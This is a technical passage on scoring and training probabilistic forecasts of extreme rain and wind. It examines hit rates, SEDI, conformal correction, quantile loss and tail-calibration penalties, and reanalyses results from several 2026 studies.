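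In theory, tail calibration describes how a forecast behaves as the threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, define it at a fixed threshold, the only version anyone can test, and add a penalty for tail miscalibration when training wind models. A higher threshold is closer to the events that matter but leaves fewer observations to test.

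### Hit rate, false alarm ratio and SEDI

Many studies of extremes report detection scores instead. These need a fixed danger level and a rule for turning the forecast into a warning, after which every day falls into one of four groups: a hits, b false alarms, c misses and d quiet days without a warning. Then:

- hit rate H = a / (a + c)
- false alarm ratio = b / (a + b)
- false alarm rate F = b / (b + d)

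The false alarm *rate* is the share of quiet days that had a warning, and it is easily confused with the false alarm ratio. The rate is usually tiny for rare events because there are so many quiet days.

The symmetric extremal dependence index, or SEDI, combines H and F:

SEDI = ln( F(1 − H) / (H(1 − F)) ) / ln( F·H·(1 − F)·(1 − H) ).

This score is 0 when warnings are as common on quiet days as before events, and its maximum is 1. Ferro and Stephenson proposed it in 2011 because, as events become rarer, scores such as the threat score approach trivial values even for skilful forecasts.

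The table shows these scores for 220 days from the mixture of day types. Of those days, 14 have more than 40 mm. Both warning rules use the same correct forecasts.

| Warn when | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median is above 40 mm | 6 | 8 | 5 | 43% | 45% | 0.66 |
| P90 is above 40 mm | 14 | 0 | 41 | 100% | 75% | 1 |

The hit rate hides the 41 false alarms, and on its own it is best for a forecaster who warns every day. The false alarm ratio hides the eight misses, and it favours a forecaster who warns only when almost certain. SEDI should balance the two, but it goes to its maximum whenever there are no misses, whatever the number of false alarms. (Strictly, the formula has no value at H = 1, and 1 is its limit.)

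SEDI can also be high when most warnings are false. Suppose 10 events occur in 10,000 days, and a forecaster issues 100 warnings and catches 8 of the events. The false alarm ratio is 92%, but F is only 0.9% and SEDI is 0.93. Whether such warnings are worth having depends on the cost-loss ratio, which SEDI doesn't include.

A fairer comparison adjusts each model's warning level until it issues as many warnings as there are events, so a model gains nothing by forecasting higher values everywhere. All of these scores also leave out the size of the forecast error. With a danger level of 40 mm, a forecast of 41 mm before 200 mm of rain counts as a hit, while a forecast of 39 mm before 41 mm of rain counts as a miss.

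### Conformal correction

If the checks show that P90 is too low, the forecaster can correct it without retraining the model. Romano, Patterson and Candès described the best-known way in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). They worked with ranges that have a lower and an upper end, but the idea is easiest to see for P90 alone:

1. Train the model on some of the days and hold back n others.
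2. For each held-back day, subtract the forecast P90 from the outcome.
3. Sort these differences and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is roughly their 90th percentile.
4. Add it to every future P90.

The next outcome has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the corrected P90, however bad the model is. This requires only that the new day and the held-back days be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

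This guarantee holds only on average across days. Suppose a forecaster always issues half the correct P90. With plenty of held-back days, the correction is 5 mm.

| Type of day | Forecast before | Exceeded by rain | Forecast after | Exceeded by rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 1 mm | 18% | 6 mm | 0% |
| Running example | 22.5 mm | 18% | 27.5 mm | 18% |
| Stormy day | 65 mm | 45% | 70 mm | 36% |
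| All days | | 20% | | 5% |

The guarantee holds comfortably overall because rain no longer exceeds the forecast on any of the many calm days, but on stormy days rain still exceeds the "90%" level more than a third of the time. The average quantile loss falls only from 3.77 to 3.57, compared with 2.80 for the correct forecasts.

No method can guarantee 90% coverage in every weather situation without further assumptions, unless it issues uselessly wide ranges. A forecaster can do better by calculating a separate correction for each group of days, such as those with a high forecast. In the example, the stormy days would then get the 65 mm they need.

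Each group needs enough held-back days of its own. At 18 stormy days a year, the 9 days needed for a finite P90 correction take half a year to collect, and the 999 needed for P99.9 take 55 years, unless we trust a Pareto tail fitted to fewer days.

Exchangeability is also doubtful for weather. Held-back days from the 1990s may not represent a warmer climate, and a new dam abruptly changes a river's flow. Updating the correction with recent days helps with slow changes, but few recent days are extreme, so the correction adapts much faster to ordinary weather than to storms.

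## Two rainfall experiments with the same network and a different loss

Two studies from May 2026 tested quantile loss on heavy rain by keeping the body of a network and replacing its loss. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon forecast the next hour of rain over the Netherlands. Najafi and colleagues estimated daily rain in Florida, California and Texas. Both found that forecasts of the upper percentiles detected far more heavy rain than a network with one output. Only the Dutch study reports false alarm ratios, and only the American study checks reliability. The published figures are detailed enough to work out part of what each study leaves out.

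### How the Dutch experiment worked

The network, SmaAt-UNet, takes eighteen radar maps from the past 90 minutes and returns twelve for the next hour, one every five minutes. Each map has 288 × 288 cells of one square kilometre. van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon trained one version on squared error, one on absolute error, and one on the sum of the quantile losses for the median, P90 and P95. The quantile version differs only in its last layer, which returns three maps for each forecast time instead of one. The training data came from 2016–2018 and the test data from 2019.

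The sum gives the median a weight of 1 and each of the two upper percentiles a weight of 0.5. The researchers tried several weights and kept the one that gave the median output the lowest squared error on validation data. They therefore tuned the quantile network on the same score it later won on, while the squared-error network had no such setting to tune. They trained each version five times but tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so the results don't show how much the runs differed.

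The experiments used only samples in which it was raining in at least half of the cells of the last map to be forecast. This rule comes from *SmaAt-UNet* (Trebing, Stańczyk and Mehrkanoon, 2020), the paper that introduced the network, and keeps 1.74% of all samples. Half of the map is about 41,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the Netherlands, so the rule excludes samples with only a thunderstorm over one province.

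The rule also selects samples by their outcome, which a forecaster cannot know in advance. Suppose a certain radar picture leads to widespread rain one time in five, and only those cases enter the data. Rain would exceed a P90 that is correct for the selected cases in 10% of them, but in only about 2% of all cases if the other cases rarely exceeded it. The network's percentiles would then be too high for everyday use.

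Trebing and colleagues warned that such training may bias a network towards rain, and proposed a second test on maps that are at least 20% wet. In *SSA-UNet*, Turzi and Mehrkanoon (2025) ran that test on the squared-error version. On both kinds of data, its squared error was about half that of persistence, which repeats the last radar map. The quantile version has been tested only on the half-wet maps, so its hit rates and false alarm ratios apply to widespread rain.

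### How a median forecast won on squared error

| Training loss | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0151 | 0.0424 |
| Absolute error | 0.0161 | 0.0348 |
| Quantile loss, median output | 0.0138 | 0.0345 |

The median output has an 8.6% lower squared error than the network trained on squared error. The true mean has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast, so unless the difference is due to chance in the test data, the median output must have been closer to the true mean than the squared-error network was. The gain must therefore come from better training, not from predicting the median instead of the mean.

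The absolute-error network and the median output both estimate the median, so comparing them helps show what the extra outputs did. Adding P90 and P95 lowered the absolute error by only 0.8% but the squared error by 14.3%, so the extra outputs mainly helped the network avoid large errors.

Imani and White (2018), in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*, also found that training a network to predict a whole distribution improved its single-number forecasts. Their evidence suggested that such losses help because they have better-behaved gradients and are easier to optimise, rather than because they reduce overfitting or produce better internal features.

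Quantile loss usually gains much less than it did in the Dutch experiment. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (Rudenko, Bulgakov et al., 2026) compared 18 losses on 41 tabular data sets. Its quantile networks forecast the average of all their predicted quantiles, which approximates the mean, the quantity that squared error targets. Across four network designs, quantile loss lowered the root mean squared error by a median of 0.4–0.6%, compared with 4.4% in the Dutch experiment. In one of the designs, a better optimiser improved the squared-error network by 1.5%, more than twice what quantile loss gained with the old optimiser.

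Rain is more skewed than most tabular data, which could explain part of the difference, as could tuning and luck. The squared-error network was not unusually weak, since its error was half that of persistence, as was Turzi and Mehrkanoon's. But individual results for this family of networks vary a lot. Turzi and Mehrkanoon's modified design cut the squared error by 24% when it forecast six maps, but by less than 1% when it forecast twelve. The 8.6% gain is plausible, but its size is uncertain without the spread between runs.

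### Heavy rain over the Netherlands

The next table covers rain of at least 10 mm per hour. Its fourth column is the number of forecast events divided by the number of observed events, which *PARDIG* (2026), a paper on satellite rainfall estimates, calls the frequency bias. We can calculate it from the previous two columns by dividing the hit rate by 1 minus the false alarm ratio.

| Forecast | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Forecast events per observed event | Threat score |
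|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.153 | 0.844 | 1.0 | 0.088 |
| Squared error | 0.073 | 0.756 | 0.3 | 0.059 |
| Squared error, with time of day and year | 0.140 | 0.741 | 0.5 | 0.103 |
| Absolute error | 0.111 | 0.683 | 0.4 | 0.092 |
| Quantile loss, median | 0.144 | 0.646 | 0.4 | 0.117 |
| Quantile loss, P90 | 0.456 | 0.788 | 2.2 | 0.174 |
| Quantile loss, P95 | 0.563 | 0.831 | 3.3 | 0.153 |

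The median output caught twice as many events as the squared-error network and had a lower false alarm ratio. Raising every forecast would usually have increased both figures, so this is an improvement in skill. But the squared-error network was a weak baseline, since persistence also caught twice as many events as it did.

A month later, van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *Temporal Context Conditioning for Seasonality-Aware Precipitation Nowcasting of High-Intensity Rainfall*, got a similar improvement with squared error by giving the same network the time of day and the time of year as inputs. This added about 1% more parameters. The mean squared error stayed at 0.0151, but the hit rate at 10 mm per hour nearly doubled. At 20 mm per hour, this network did better than the quantile network's median, with a hit rate of 9.4% against 7.6% and a threat score of 0.066 against 0.060. The original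 network's low hit rate was therefore due partly to squared error and partly to missing information about the time of day and year.

Much of P90's higher hit rate comes from warning more often. It gave 2.2 warnings for each observed event, compared with 0.3 from the squared-error network. Its better threat score is also unsurprising. By the rule from the section on warnings, a forecaster with a threat score of 0.174 maximises that score by warning at a probability of about 15%, and P90 is the closest of the three outputs to that level.

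The evidence of skill is better at 20 mm per hour. P90 caught 28.2% of events, against 5.3% for the squared-error network, and P90's false alarm ratio was slightly lower, at 85.9% against 86.7%. Lowering the squared-error network's warning level would also catch more events, but would normally raise its false alarm ratio.

The paper does not report coverage, the share of cases in which rain stays at or below each percentile, but its false alarm ratios allow a partial check. If a reliable median forecast is at least 10 mm per hour, the chance of at least 10 mm per hour must be 50% or more, so at most half of those forecasts should be false alarms. For the median output, 65% were false alarms at 10 mm per hour and 80% at 20 mm per hour. The median was therefore too high when it forecast heavy rain, even though it forecast heavy rain too rarely overall.

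P90 and P95 pass the same test, which allows them false alarm ratios of up to 90% and 95%. But the test is so lenient at those levels that passing it is only weak evidence that rain exceeds P90 one time in ten.

### Three American states

Najafi and colleagues' downscaling network takes fifteen weather variables from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a 25 km grid, and estimates the same day's rain on a much finer grid derived from rain gauges. Because the network is given that day's weather, a hit is easier than it would be in a forecast for the next day.

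The comparison network has the same body but only one output, and it is trained on absolute error with weights that rise with the observed rain. An error in a cell with 170 mm counts 20 times as much as the same error in a dry cell. As an earlier section showed, such weights raise the target above the median. When Najafi and colleagues raised the largest weight from 2 to 5, the average forecast rose by 72.5%.

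The quantile network has four outputs, for the median, P95, P99 and P99.9. The Florida test set contains 11.6 million pixel-days (one grid cell on one day), and rain reached 200 mm on 2,111 of them. The single-output network detected 88 of these events, and the P99.9 output detected 1,598.

The results tables give hits and SEDI, but not false alarms. SEDI depends only on the hit rate and the false alarm rate, so we can solve the formula in Ferro and Stephenson's *Extremal Dependence Indices* for the false alarm rate and multiply it by the number of pixel-days without an event to estimate the number of false alarms. The last two columns of the next table are estimates made this way.

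| Florida, at least 200 mm in a day | Hits | SEDI | False alarms (estimate) | False alarms per hit (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | 88 | 0.564 | 140 | 1.5 |
| Median | 14 | 0.405 | 80 | 6 |
| P99.9 | 1,598 | 0.932 | 17,000 | 11 |

The P99.9 output caught eighteen times as many events but raised roughly 120 times as many false alarms. It gave almost nine warnings for each event that happened. This trade-off is worthwhile for the people P99.9 is meant to serve, because someone who should act at a 0.1% chance can tolerate 999 false alarms per hit. Someone with a cost-loss ratio above about 9% would lose money by acting on all of these warnings.

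These false-alarm estimates are reliable to an order of magnitude, but not to two digits. Because the published SEDI is rounded, the count for P99.9 could be anywhere from 16,000 to 18,000. A bigger problem is that the paper prints two SEDI values, 0.922 and 0.932, for a second version of the network that has 1,558 hits. These imply about 24,000 and 8,000 false alarms, respectively.

At 300 mm, P99.9 caught 19 of 75 events with a SEDI of 0.710, which corresponds to about 4,700 false alarms, or 250 per hit. The single-output network caught none.

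In California the P99.9 output caught 534 of 537 events of at least 200 mm and all 15 of at least 300 mm, with a SEDI of 0.996 or more. Najafi and colleagues call this near-perfect detection, but false alarms barely affect SEDI when there are so few misses. At 200 mm, a SEDI of 0.996 is compatible with false alarms on up to 1.3% of all other pixel-days, nine times the estimated rate in Florida. At 300 mm, where the output missed no events, SEDI would be 1 whatever the number of false alarms.

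In Texas, hits rose from 2 to 8,776 out of 10,720 pixel-days. SEDI implies false alarms on about 0.6% of the other pixel-days, four times the Florida rate.

### How often rain exceeded the percentiles

Najafi and colleagues did count exceedances, here for the version of the network whose training data included artificial storms.

| Output | Intended | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| P95 | 5% | 4.93% | 2.02% |
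| P99 | 1% | 1.76% | 0.73% |
| P99.9 | 0.10% | 0.43% | 0.16% |

In Florida, rain exceeds the P95 at close to the intended rate, but it exceeds the P99.9 more than four times as often as it should. California's low exceedance rate for the P95 is not necessarily a fault. About 78% of pixel-days there are dry, and wherever the chance of rain is below 5%, the correct P95 is zero and rain exceeds it less than 5% of the time.

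The researchers also report that on Florida days with more than 1 mm of rain, rain exceeded P99.9 fifteen times as often as intended. That figure overstates the fault because the days were selected by their outcome. Nearly every exceedance of a P99.9 happens on a wet day, so leaving out the dry days keeps nearly all the exceedances and removes most of the cases. The wet-day factor of fifteen is consistent with the overall factor of four if about 28% of pixel-days have more than 1 mm. Even a perfect P99.9 would then be exceeded about 3.5 times as often as intended on wet days. The overall factor is the better guide, and grouping the days by the forecast would be better still.

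The sixfold weight on wet days complicates the comparison further, because it moves the targets of P95, P99 and P99.9. If p is the chance of a wet day and the output lies above the wet threshold, the loss is smallest when rain exceeds the output with probability

(1 − τ)(1 + 5p)/6.

With a 30% chance of a wet day, the loss sets the target for the output labelled P99.9 at a level that rain exceeds 0.04% of the time, not 0.10%. The observed 0.43% is therefore about ten times the rate the loss implies. For P95 the loss implies a rate of about 2%, so the observed 4.93% is probably close to the nominal 5% only because two errors cancel, a target level that is too high and a network that falls short of it.

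Najafi and colleagues found the same shift by experiment. Without extra weight, rain exceeded the predicted median on about 32% of days. When they put a smaller extra weight on every output, including the median, that share fell to 25.6%. They then left the median unweighted.

### Sorting, positive steps and separate layers

Much of the paper is about how to keep the four outputs from crossing. One method sorts the outputs during training, which sends the training signal for P99.9 to whichever output is largest in that cell at that moment. Najafi and colleagues argue that this prevents any output from specialising. They instead used positive steps between the outputs, so the signal for P99.9 always reaches the same parts of the network. They also gave each percentile its own last layer. The table shows each design's result on the 75 Florida pixel-days with at least 300 mm of rain.

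| Design | Hits | SEDI |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting during training, shared last layer | 10 | 0.567 |
| Positive steps, shared last layer | 19 | 0.708 |
| Positive steps, separate last layers | 23 | 0.735 |
| As above, with an extra layer before P99.9 | 0 | −0.210 |
| Sorting after training, shared last layer | 29 | 0.774 |

The increase from 10 to 19 hits is probably real, but the increase from 19 to 23 is within the variation between training runs. When the researchers trained the final design from five random starting points, the standard deviation was about 4 for hits and 0.035 for SEDI. All of these comparisons rest on 75 pixel-days, many of which may belong to the same few storms.

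The last row weakens the case for the new design. A network with one shared last layer, which sorted its outputs only after training, caught more events than the full design at 300 mm and at 200 mm (79.5% against 73.8% at 200 mm). Sorting during training seems harmful, but sorting only after training avoids it as well as positive steps do.

Najafi and colleagues object that the simpler network's distributions were worse. In Florida, its typical gap between the median and P99 was 38–138 mm, depending on how much rain fell, compared with 8–22 mm for the full design. They attribute this to a redirected training signal, but sorting after training can't redirect that signal. The wider gap isn't obviously a fault. Rain should exceed P99 on 1% of pixel-days. It exceeded the simpler network's P99 on 1.62% and the full design's on 1.76%, so the narrower range was slightly less reliable. In California,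 the two designs were almost indistinguishable.

Positive steps did worse in Brettin and Zanna's tests, but their nineteen levels gave errors eighteen steps to build up over, instead of three.

Najafi and colleagues concluded from the failed design with the extra layer that the 25 km input data, not the size of the network, limit detection at 300 mm. One badly performing extension is weak evidence for that, and the same kind of network detected 64% of the 2,265 events of 300 mm or more in Texas, also with 25 km inputs. Florida's scattered thunderstorms may show up less clearly in coarse data than the storms of the Texas coast, but only a test with finer inputs could show this.

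### Eighty-three artificial storms

Najafi and colleagues added 83 artificial days of extreme rain to about 12,400 real ones. A second neural network, trained on the real record, generated the artificial days. The median output's hits in Florida rose from 14 to 1,038, while the hits on P99.9 fell slightly, from 1,598 to 1,558.

The median's SEDI rose from 0.405 to 0.866, which implies about 1,200 false alarms, or 1.1 per hit. Both figures are much better than the single-output network's. The result also casts doubt on the explanation that the median caught few extremes because the true median was low at most locations. An estimated 47% of the new median's forecasts of at least 200 mm came true, compared with about 14% without the artificial days, and a reliable median needs 50% or more. So the true median was probably above 200 mm on many of those days, and the original network had failed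 to learn it from a record with few such storms.

The remedy did not work in California, where it lowered the median's SEDI at 200 mm from 0.833 to 0.739. The researchers did not try it in Texas. Even in Florida, using 186 artificial days instead of 83 raised the errors.

### Loss, network design or a higher forecast

Najafi and colleagues conclude that "the dominant bottleneck at extremes is the loss", but their results are more mixed. The median trained on quantile loss caught fewer extremes than the single-output network, and artificial data multiplied its hits by 74 without any change of loss.

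Their comparison with an ensemble raises a second doubt. They trained five single-output networks from different starting points and took the P99.9 of the five estimates, in effect the highest. This ensemble caught 56% of the Florida events of at least 200 mm. Its SEDI of 0.885 implies about 2,200 false alarms, or two per hit, compared with eleven per hit for the quantile network's P99.9. On this estimate, someone with a cost-loss ratio of 20% would have been better off with the ensemble. The 56% hit rate is puzzling, since the highest of five estimates caught thirteen times as many events as a single network. The five networks probably differed from the original in more than their starting points.

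The ensemble detects events, but it is not reliable. Rain exceeded the ensemble's P99.9 on 25.0% of pixel-days, its P99 on 25.1% and its P95 on 25.6%. Thirty runs of one network with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, did no better. Differences between networks, or between runs of one network, reflect uncertainty in the model's estimate and leave out most of the uncertainty about the rain.

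Neither method had enough estimates to forecast P99.9 well. The outcome should exceed P99.9 one time in 1,000, but even if the estimates were perfect random draws from the true distribution, it would exceed the highest of five one time in six and the highest of thirty one time in 31. A network that forecasts a full distribution with a heavy tail would have been a stronger comparison, but Najafi and colleagues did not include one.

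In Florida, the clearest contribution of quantile loss is therefore a set of percentiles, up to P99, that rain exceeds at roughly the stated rates. In the Netherlands, it is a better-trained median. Network design also mattered, at least where sorting during training did harm, and better data or inputs brought gains as large as those from changing the loss for the median.

The missing experiment for the upper percentiles would compare the percentile output with the single-output network at the same number of warnings. A researcher could do this simply by lowering the single-output network's warning level, which in Florida would mean issuing about 18,000 warnings instead of about 220. The network's hits at that level would show how much of the rise from 88 to 1,598 hits is skill and how much comes from forecasting more rain.

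## Wind forecasts trained to be reliable in the tail

Najafi and colleagues checked how often rain exceeded their predicted percentiles only after training the network. Wessel and colleagues (2026) instead included a measure of reliability on extreme days in the loss. Their experiment directly tests whether the choice of loss can make forecast probabilities of dangerous weather reliable.

### Three models for 124 stations

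The models correct the UK Met Office's forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 weather stations. They take the mean and spread of the Met Office's ensemble and the time of year, and predict a full distribution of wind speed at the station. The researchers trained the models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on data from January 2021 to March 2022. The researchers counted winds above 12.5 m/s, about the 97.5th percentile of the training data, as extreme. If every station reported every day, the training data would contain about 2,000 such cases, many from the same storms.

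- Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a standard method in weather services, assumes a bell curve cut off at zero. Its centre depends linearly on the ensemble mean, and the logarithm of its width depends linearly on the ensemble spread.
- The regression network uses the same cut-off bell curve, but a small neural network sets the centre and width.
- The generative network assumes no shape. It turns random noise into possible wind speeds, and 250 of these make up one forecast.

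The researchers fitted EMOS separately to four groups of stations with similar winds. They trained each kind of network on all the stations at once and repeated the training 100 times from different random starting points.

### How the loss works

Every model starts from the CRPS, to which the researchers add a second term with a weight γ (gamma):

loss = average CRPS + γ × extra term.

The extra term can be the threshold-weighted CRPS above 12.5 m/s. Errors in the forecast probability above that speed then count 1 + γ times, or six times with γ = 5, and the loss remains proper.

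The other choice is a direct penalty for tail miscalibration, which combines the occurrence and severity checks described earlier:

1. For each case with wind above 12.5 m/s, calculate the share used in the severity check.
2. Sort the n shares. If the forecast severity is right, they lie close to 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1.
3. Multiply each share by the occurrence ratio.
4. Average the absolute differences between these products and 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1.

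Suppose four cases exceed the threshold, with shares of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. These differ from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 by 0.05 on average. But if the forecast probabilities of exceeding the threshold add up to 3.2 instead of 4, the occurrence ratio is 4/3.2 = 1.25, and the penalty rises to 0.16.

The third step is essential. When the researchers left it out of the penalty, the networks shifted a lot of probability above 12.5 m/s and greatly over-predicted strong winds. Results on the severity check improved, but the CRPS and the other calibration measures became much worse. This is another form of the forecaster's dilemma, because the reduced penalty uses only cases in which strong wind occurred.

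The full penalty can't replace the CRPS either, because a forecaster who issued the climatological distribution every morning would have a penalty near zero.

The penalty also makes training harder because it depends on all the extreme cases together, and a typical training batch of 2,048 cases contains only about 50 of them. The researchers therefore trained the networks on the CRPS first, then fine-tuned them by computing each update from the whole training record.

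### Nearly the same score, very different tails

EMOS trained on the CRPS alone looked reliable overall, but the tail of its forecasts was too light. When the wind exceeded 12.5 m/s, it tended to do so by more than forecast. All 100 generative networks were also miscalibrated in the tail, so using a more flexible model did not solve the problem.

The 100 regression networks had the same design and data, and differed only in their random starting values and random training order. They had almost the same CRPS and were all well calibrated overall, but above 12.5 m/s some were reasonably reliable and others were badly wrong. Training one such network and checking only its CRPS and overall calibration therefore leaves its reliability in strong winds to chance. Comparing two losses on one run each is also subject to this random variation.

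Hakvoort and colleagues found similar variation in their Dutch wind forecasts. Networks with identical settings differed so much that the researchers averaged the forecast distributions of ten networks before comparing losses.

### What the extra terms changed

The table shows results on the test period with γ = 5. Each figure is the improvement over the same kind of model trained on the CRPS alone, so a negative number means the model did worse. The figures for the networks compare averages over 100 runs.

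| Model | Extra term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | 65% | −187% | −4.8% | −1.2% |
| EMOS | Threshold weighting | 45% | −14% | −0.1% | 0.1% |
| Regression network | Tail penalty | 2% | −16% | −0.1% | −0.7% |
| Regression network | Threshold weighting | 49% | 10% | −0.1% | 0.3% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% | −42% | −1.0% | −2.0% |
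| Generative network | Threshold weighting | 49% | 1% | −0.2% | 0.4% |

The 187% increase in EMOS's overall miscalibration was smaller in absolute terms than the 65% improvement in the tail, because EMOS had very little overall miscalibration to begin with. The drawback was that its forecasts became slightly too wide.

Threshold weighting is the better choice for most purposes. It removed almost half of the tail miscalibration in all three models and barely worsened their CRPS. The direct penalty removed more of the miscalibration in two of the models, but it worsened the threshold-weighted CRPS in all three. Their forecasts of strong wind became more reliable but less accurate, because the penalty does not reward a model for distinguishing one day from another.

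Even threshold weighting improved accuracy above 12.5 m/s by less than half a percent. The study therefore gives good evidence that the forecasts became more reliable, but very little evidence that they became more accurate. It reports no hit rates or false alarm ratios, so it doesn't show whether warnings based on these forecasts would catch more storms.

The 2% for the regression network is an average across runs. The penalty most helped the runs with the least reliable tails, and slightly harmed some that were already reliable. Both extra terms greatly reduced the differences in tail calibration among the 100 runs, which matters to a forecaster who can train only a few networks.

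A penalty for overall miscalibration improved the regression network's overall calibration by 41% but worsened its tail calibration by 59%, so improving either kind of calibration can worsen the other. In the generative network, the penalty improved both, probably because wider forecasts left fewer observations outside the range of the 250 simulated winds.

### Why the extra term can help at all

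When a model can match the true distribution and has unlimited data, the choice between strictly proper scores doesn't matter. Adding the tail penalty doesn't matter either, because it is zero for the true distribution. The penalty can therefore help only if the model can't match that distribution or has too little data.

The running example shows the effect of choosing a distribution of the wrong form. Suppose a forecaster must issue an exponential distribution for that day and can choose only its mean. No exponential curve fits both the many small totals and the 120 mm total. The table gives the best mean under three losses, with a threshold of 40 mm.

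| Loss | Forecast median | Forecast chance of more than 40 mm | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 9 mm | 5% | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| CRPS + 5 × threshold-weighted CRPS | 16 mm | 17% | 15.8 | 7.2 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS alone | 19 mm | 23% | 16.5 | 7.2 |
| True distribution, for comparison | 5 mm | 18% | 14.1 | 6.9 |

Training with the CRPS alone produces a forecast that badly understates the chance of more than 40 mm. Adding the weighted term almost corrects this error but raises the median from 9 to 16 mm, further from the true median of 5 mm.

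Wessel and colleagues demonstrate the same point with two deliberately flawed forecasts. Each outcome in their simulation is a known value between −3 and 3 plus random noise from a standard normal distribution. They count an outcome as extreme if it is above 3.23, roughly the 95th percentile.

- Forecast A mixes the true distribution with a copy that is shifted up or down by 1 at random. It is calibrated overall but not in the tail.
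- Forecast B is exactly right above the known part and too wide below it. It is calibrated in the tail but not overall.

The model could adjust only the weight on each forecast. The researchers fitted it with the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density forecast for the outcome. The best mixture put 72% of the weight on A and was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. Its log score was 1.52, against 1.53 for A and 1.58 for B. As γ increased, a penalty on overall miscalibration moved the weight on A towards 100%, while the tail penalty moved it towards zero. A weighted version of the log score also moved it towards zero.

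No mixture of A and B matches the true distribution, so the choice among these losses only determined which fault remained.

### What strong weighting costs

In an earlier study, *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) trained EMOS on the threshold-weighted score alone, using forecasts two days ahead at the same 124 stations. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of local winds, the threshold-weighted CRPS improved by about 1.3% on average. The ordinary CRPS became 3.6% worse in the version that used a truncated normal distribution.

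Two methods kept most of the gain in the tail while worsening the CRPS less. Training on the CRPS plus 20 times the weighted score kept nearly all of the gain and worsened the CRPS by 1.6%. The other method was to train one model on each score and average their distributions. Giving 60% of the weight to the CRPS-trained model kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss in CRPS. With averaging, a forecaster can also change the balance later without retraining.

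Weighted training also needs a lot of data. Training on a single station's 21 months of records brought little benefit, and the weighted score improved consistently only when the researchers pooled enough stations. Higher thresholds required more stations.

The study also tested weighting errors by the observed wind, which an earlier section criticised. On test cases where the wind exceeded the 90th percentile, this training improved the CRPS by 26%. Over all cases, though, the Brier score for exceeding that percentile was 18% worse. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.) The model forecast strong winds far too often, and the scores on windy days alone did not show this.

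### How far the result reaches

A wind of 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) is a strong breeze that occurs about nine days a year at an average station. The improvement in reliability therefore applies to windy days and not necessarily to destructive storms. In the 2026 study, Wessel and colleagues got similar results with a range of thresholds, but they write that they had too little data for much higher ones. Wind speed also has a lighter tail than rainfall and lacks its long runs of exact zeros, so the same loss might behave differently on rainfall.

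The weight γ has no natural value, because the CRPS and the extra terms have different scales. The researchers tried values up to 20, and EMOS sometimes became unstable at the higher values. A forecaster would have to choose γ using data separate from the training and test periods, which is difficult when extreme cases are scarce.

The calibration measures also pool all the stations, so errors could partly cancel if forecasts were too low at exposed coastal stations and too high inland. The study doesn't report how reliable the network forecasts were at individual stations. Its code is public, but the forecasts and observations belong to the Met Office, which makes independent checks harder.

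### Learning about storms from ordinary days

Weighting the tail reduces the influence of ordinary days on training, so its value depends on how much a model can learn about storms from those days. Neural networks that forecast wind in the Netherlands seem to learn a great deal from them. The best weighting Hakvoort and colleagues found for their averaged networks counted errors at the strongest winds only about 1.6 times as much as errors near calm. It improved forecasts of winds above 12 m/s with no visible harm below that speed. One weighting that suited their linear models counted strong winds about fifty times as much as calm. Networks trained with it did worse on ordinary winds and no better on strong ones.

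The network design also mattered more than the loss. Moving from a linear model to networks raised the Brier skill score by 0.10 to 0.15, and weighting the networks' loss added about 0.05. Above 17 m/s, however, the best model was a linear one trained only on the tail, though it was poor at moderate winds.

*Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (June 2026) tested more directly how much ordinary days help in forecasting extremes. Baggio and Muzy forecast strong wind and heavy hourly rain one to six hours ahead at more than 260 stations in south-eastern France, using data from 2016 to 2018. They compared two kinds of network with the same body and inputs. One learned only whether a threshold would be exceeded, so each threshold needed its own network. The other learned the full distribution, from which Baggio and Muzy calculated the chance of exceeding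 any threshold.

The table gives the log score for the yes-or-no forecast six hours ahead. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Event | Yes-or-no network | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wind exceeded 5% of the time | 0.129 | 0.111 |
| Wind exceeded 0.5% of the time | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Rain exceeded about 4% of the time | 0.104 | 0.093 |
| Rain exceeded about 0.4% of the time | 0.031 | 0.019 |

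For wind, forecasting the full distribution scored 14% better than the yes-or-no networks, and 42% better when the event was ten times rarer, even though the yes-or-no networks were trained on that same score.

This happens because a full-distribution network learns more from each observation than a yes-or-no network does. A yes-or-no network with a threshold of 20 m/s treats a wind of 19 m/s the same as a calm and a wind of 21 m/s the same as a hurricane, and it learns mainly from the few cases above the threshold. A full-distribution network uses the exact wind speed in every case to learn how the weather shifts and widens the range of possible winds. In a simplified mathematical model, Baggio and Muzy found that as the event becomes rarer, the ratio of the full-distribution network's squared error to the yes-or-no network's shrinks roughly in proportion to the event's frequency. Their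 calculation favours the full-distribution network because they gave it the correct shape and noise level. Quantile loss at a very high level shares some of the yes-or-no network's weakness, since the size of an error does not affect its gradient.

Baggio and Muzy also found that the assumed shape of the distribution mattered little. Three different distributions for hourly rain gave similar scores, although one was slightly worse. They conclude that extremes a few hours ahead come mostly from predictable shifts of the whole distribution. The light tails in the British forecasts may not contradict this, because those forecasts looked three days ahead, when more of the wind is unpredictable and the shape of the tail probably matters more. Baggio and Muzy also tested only the probability of passing a threshold, not how far beyond it the wind or rain went.

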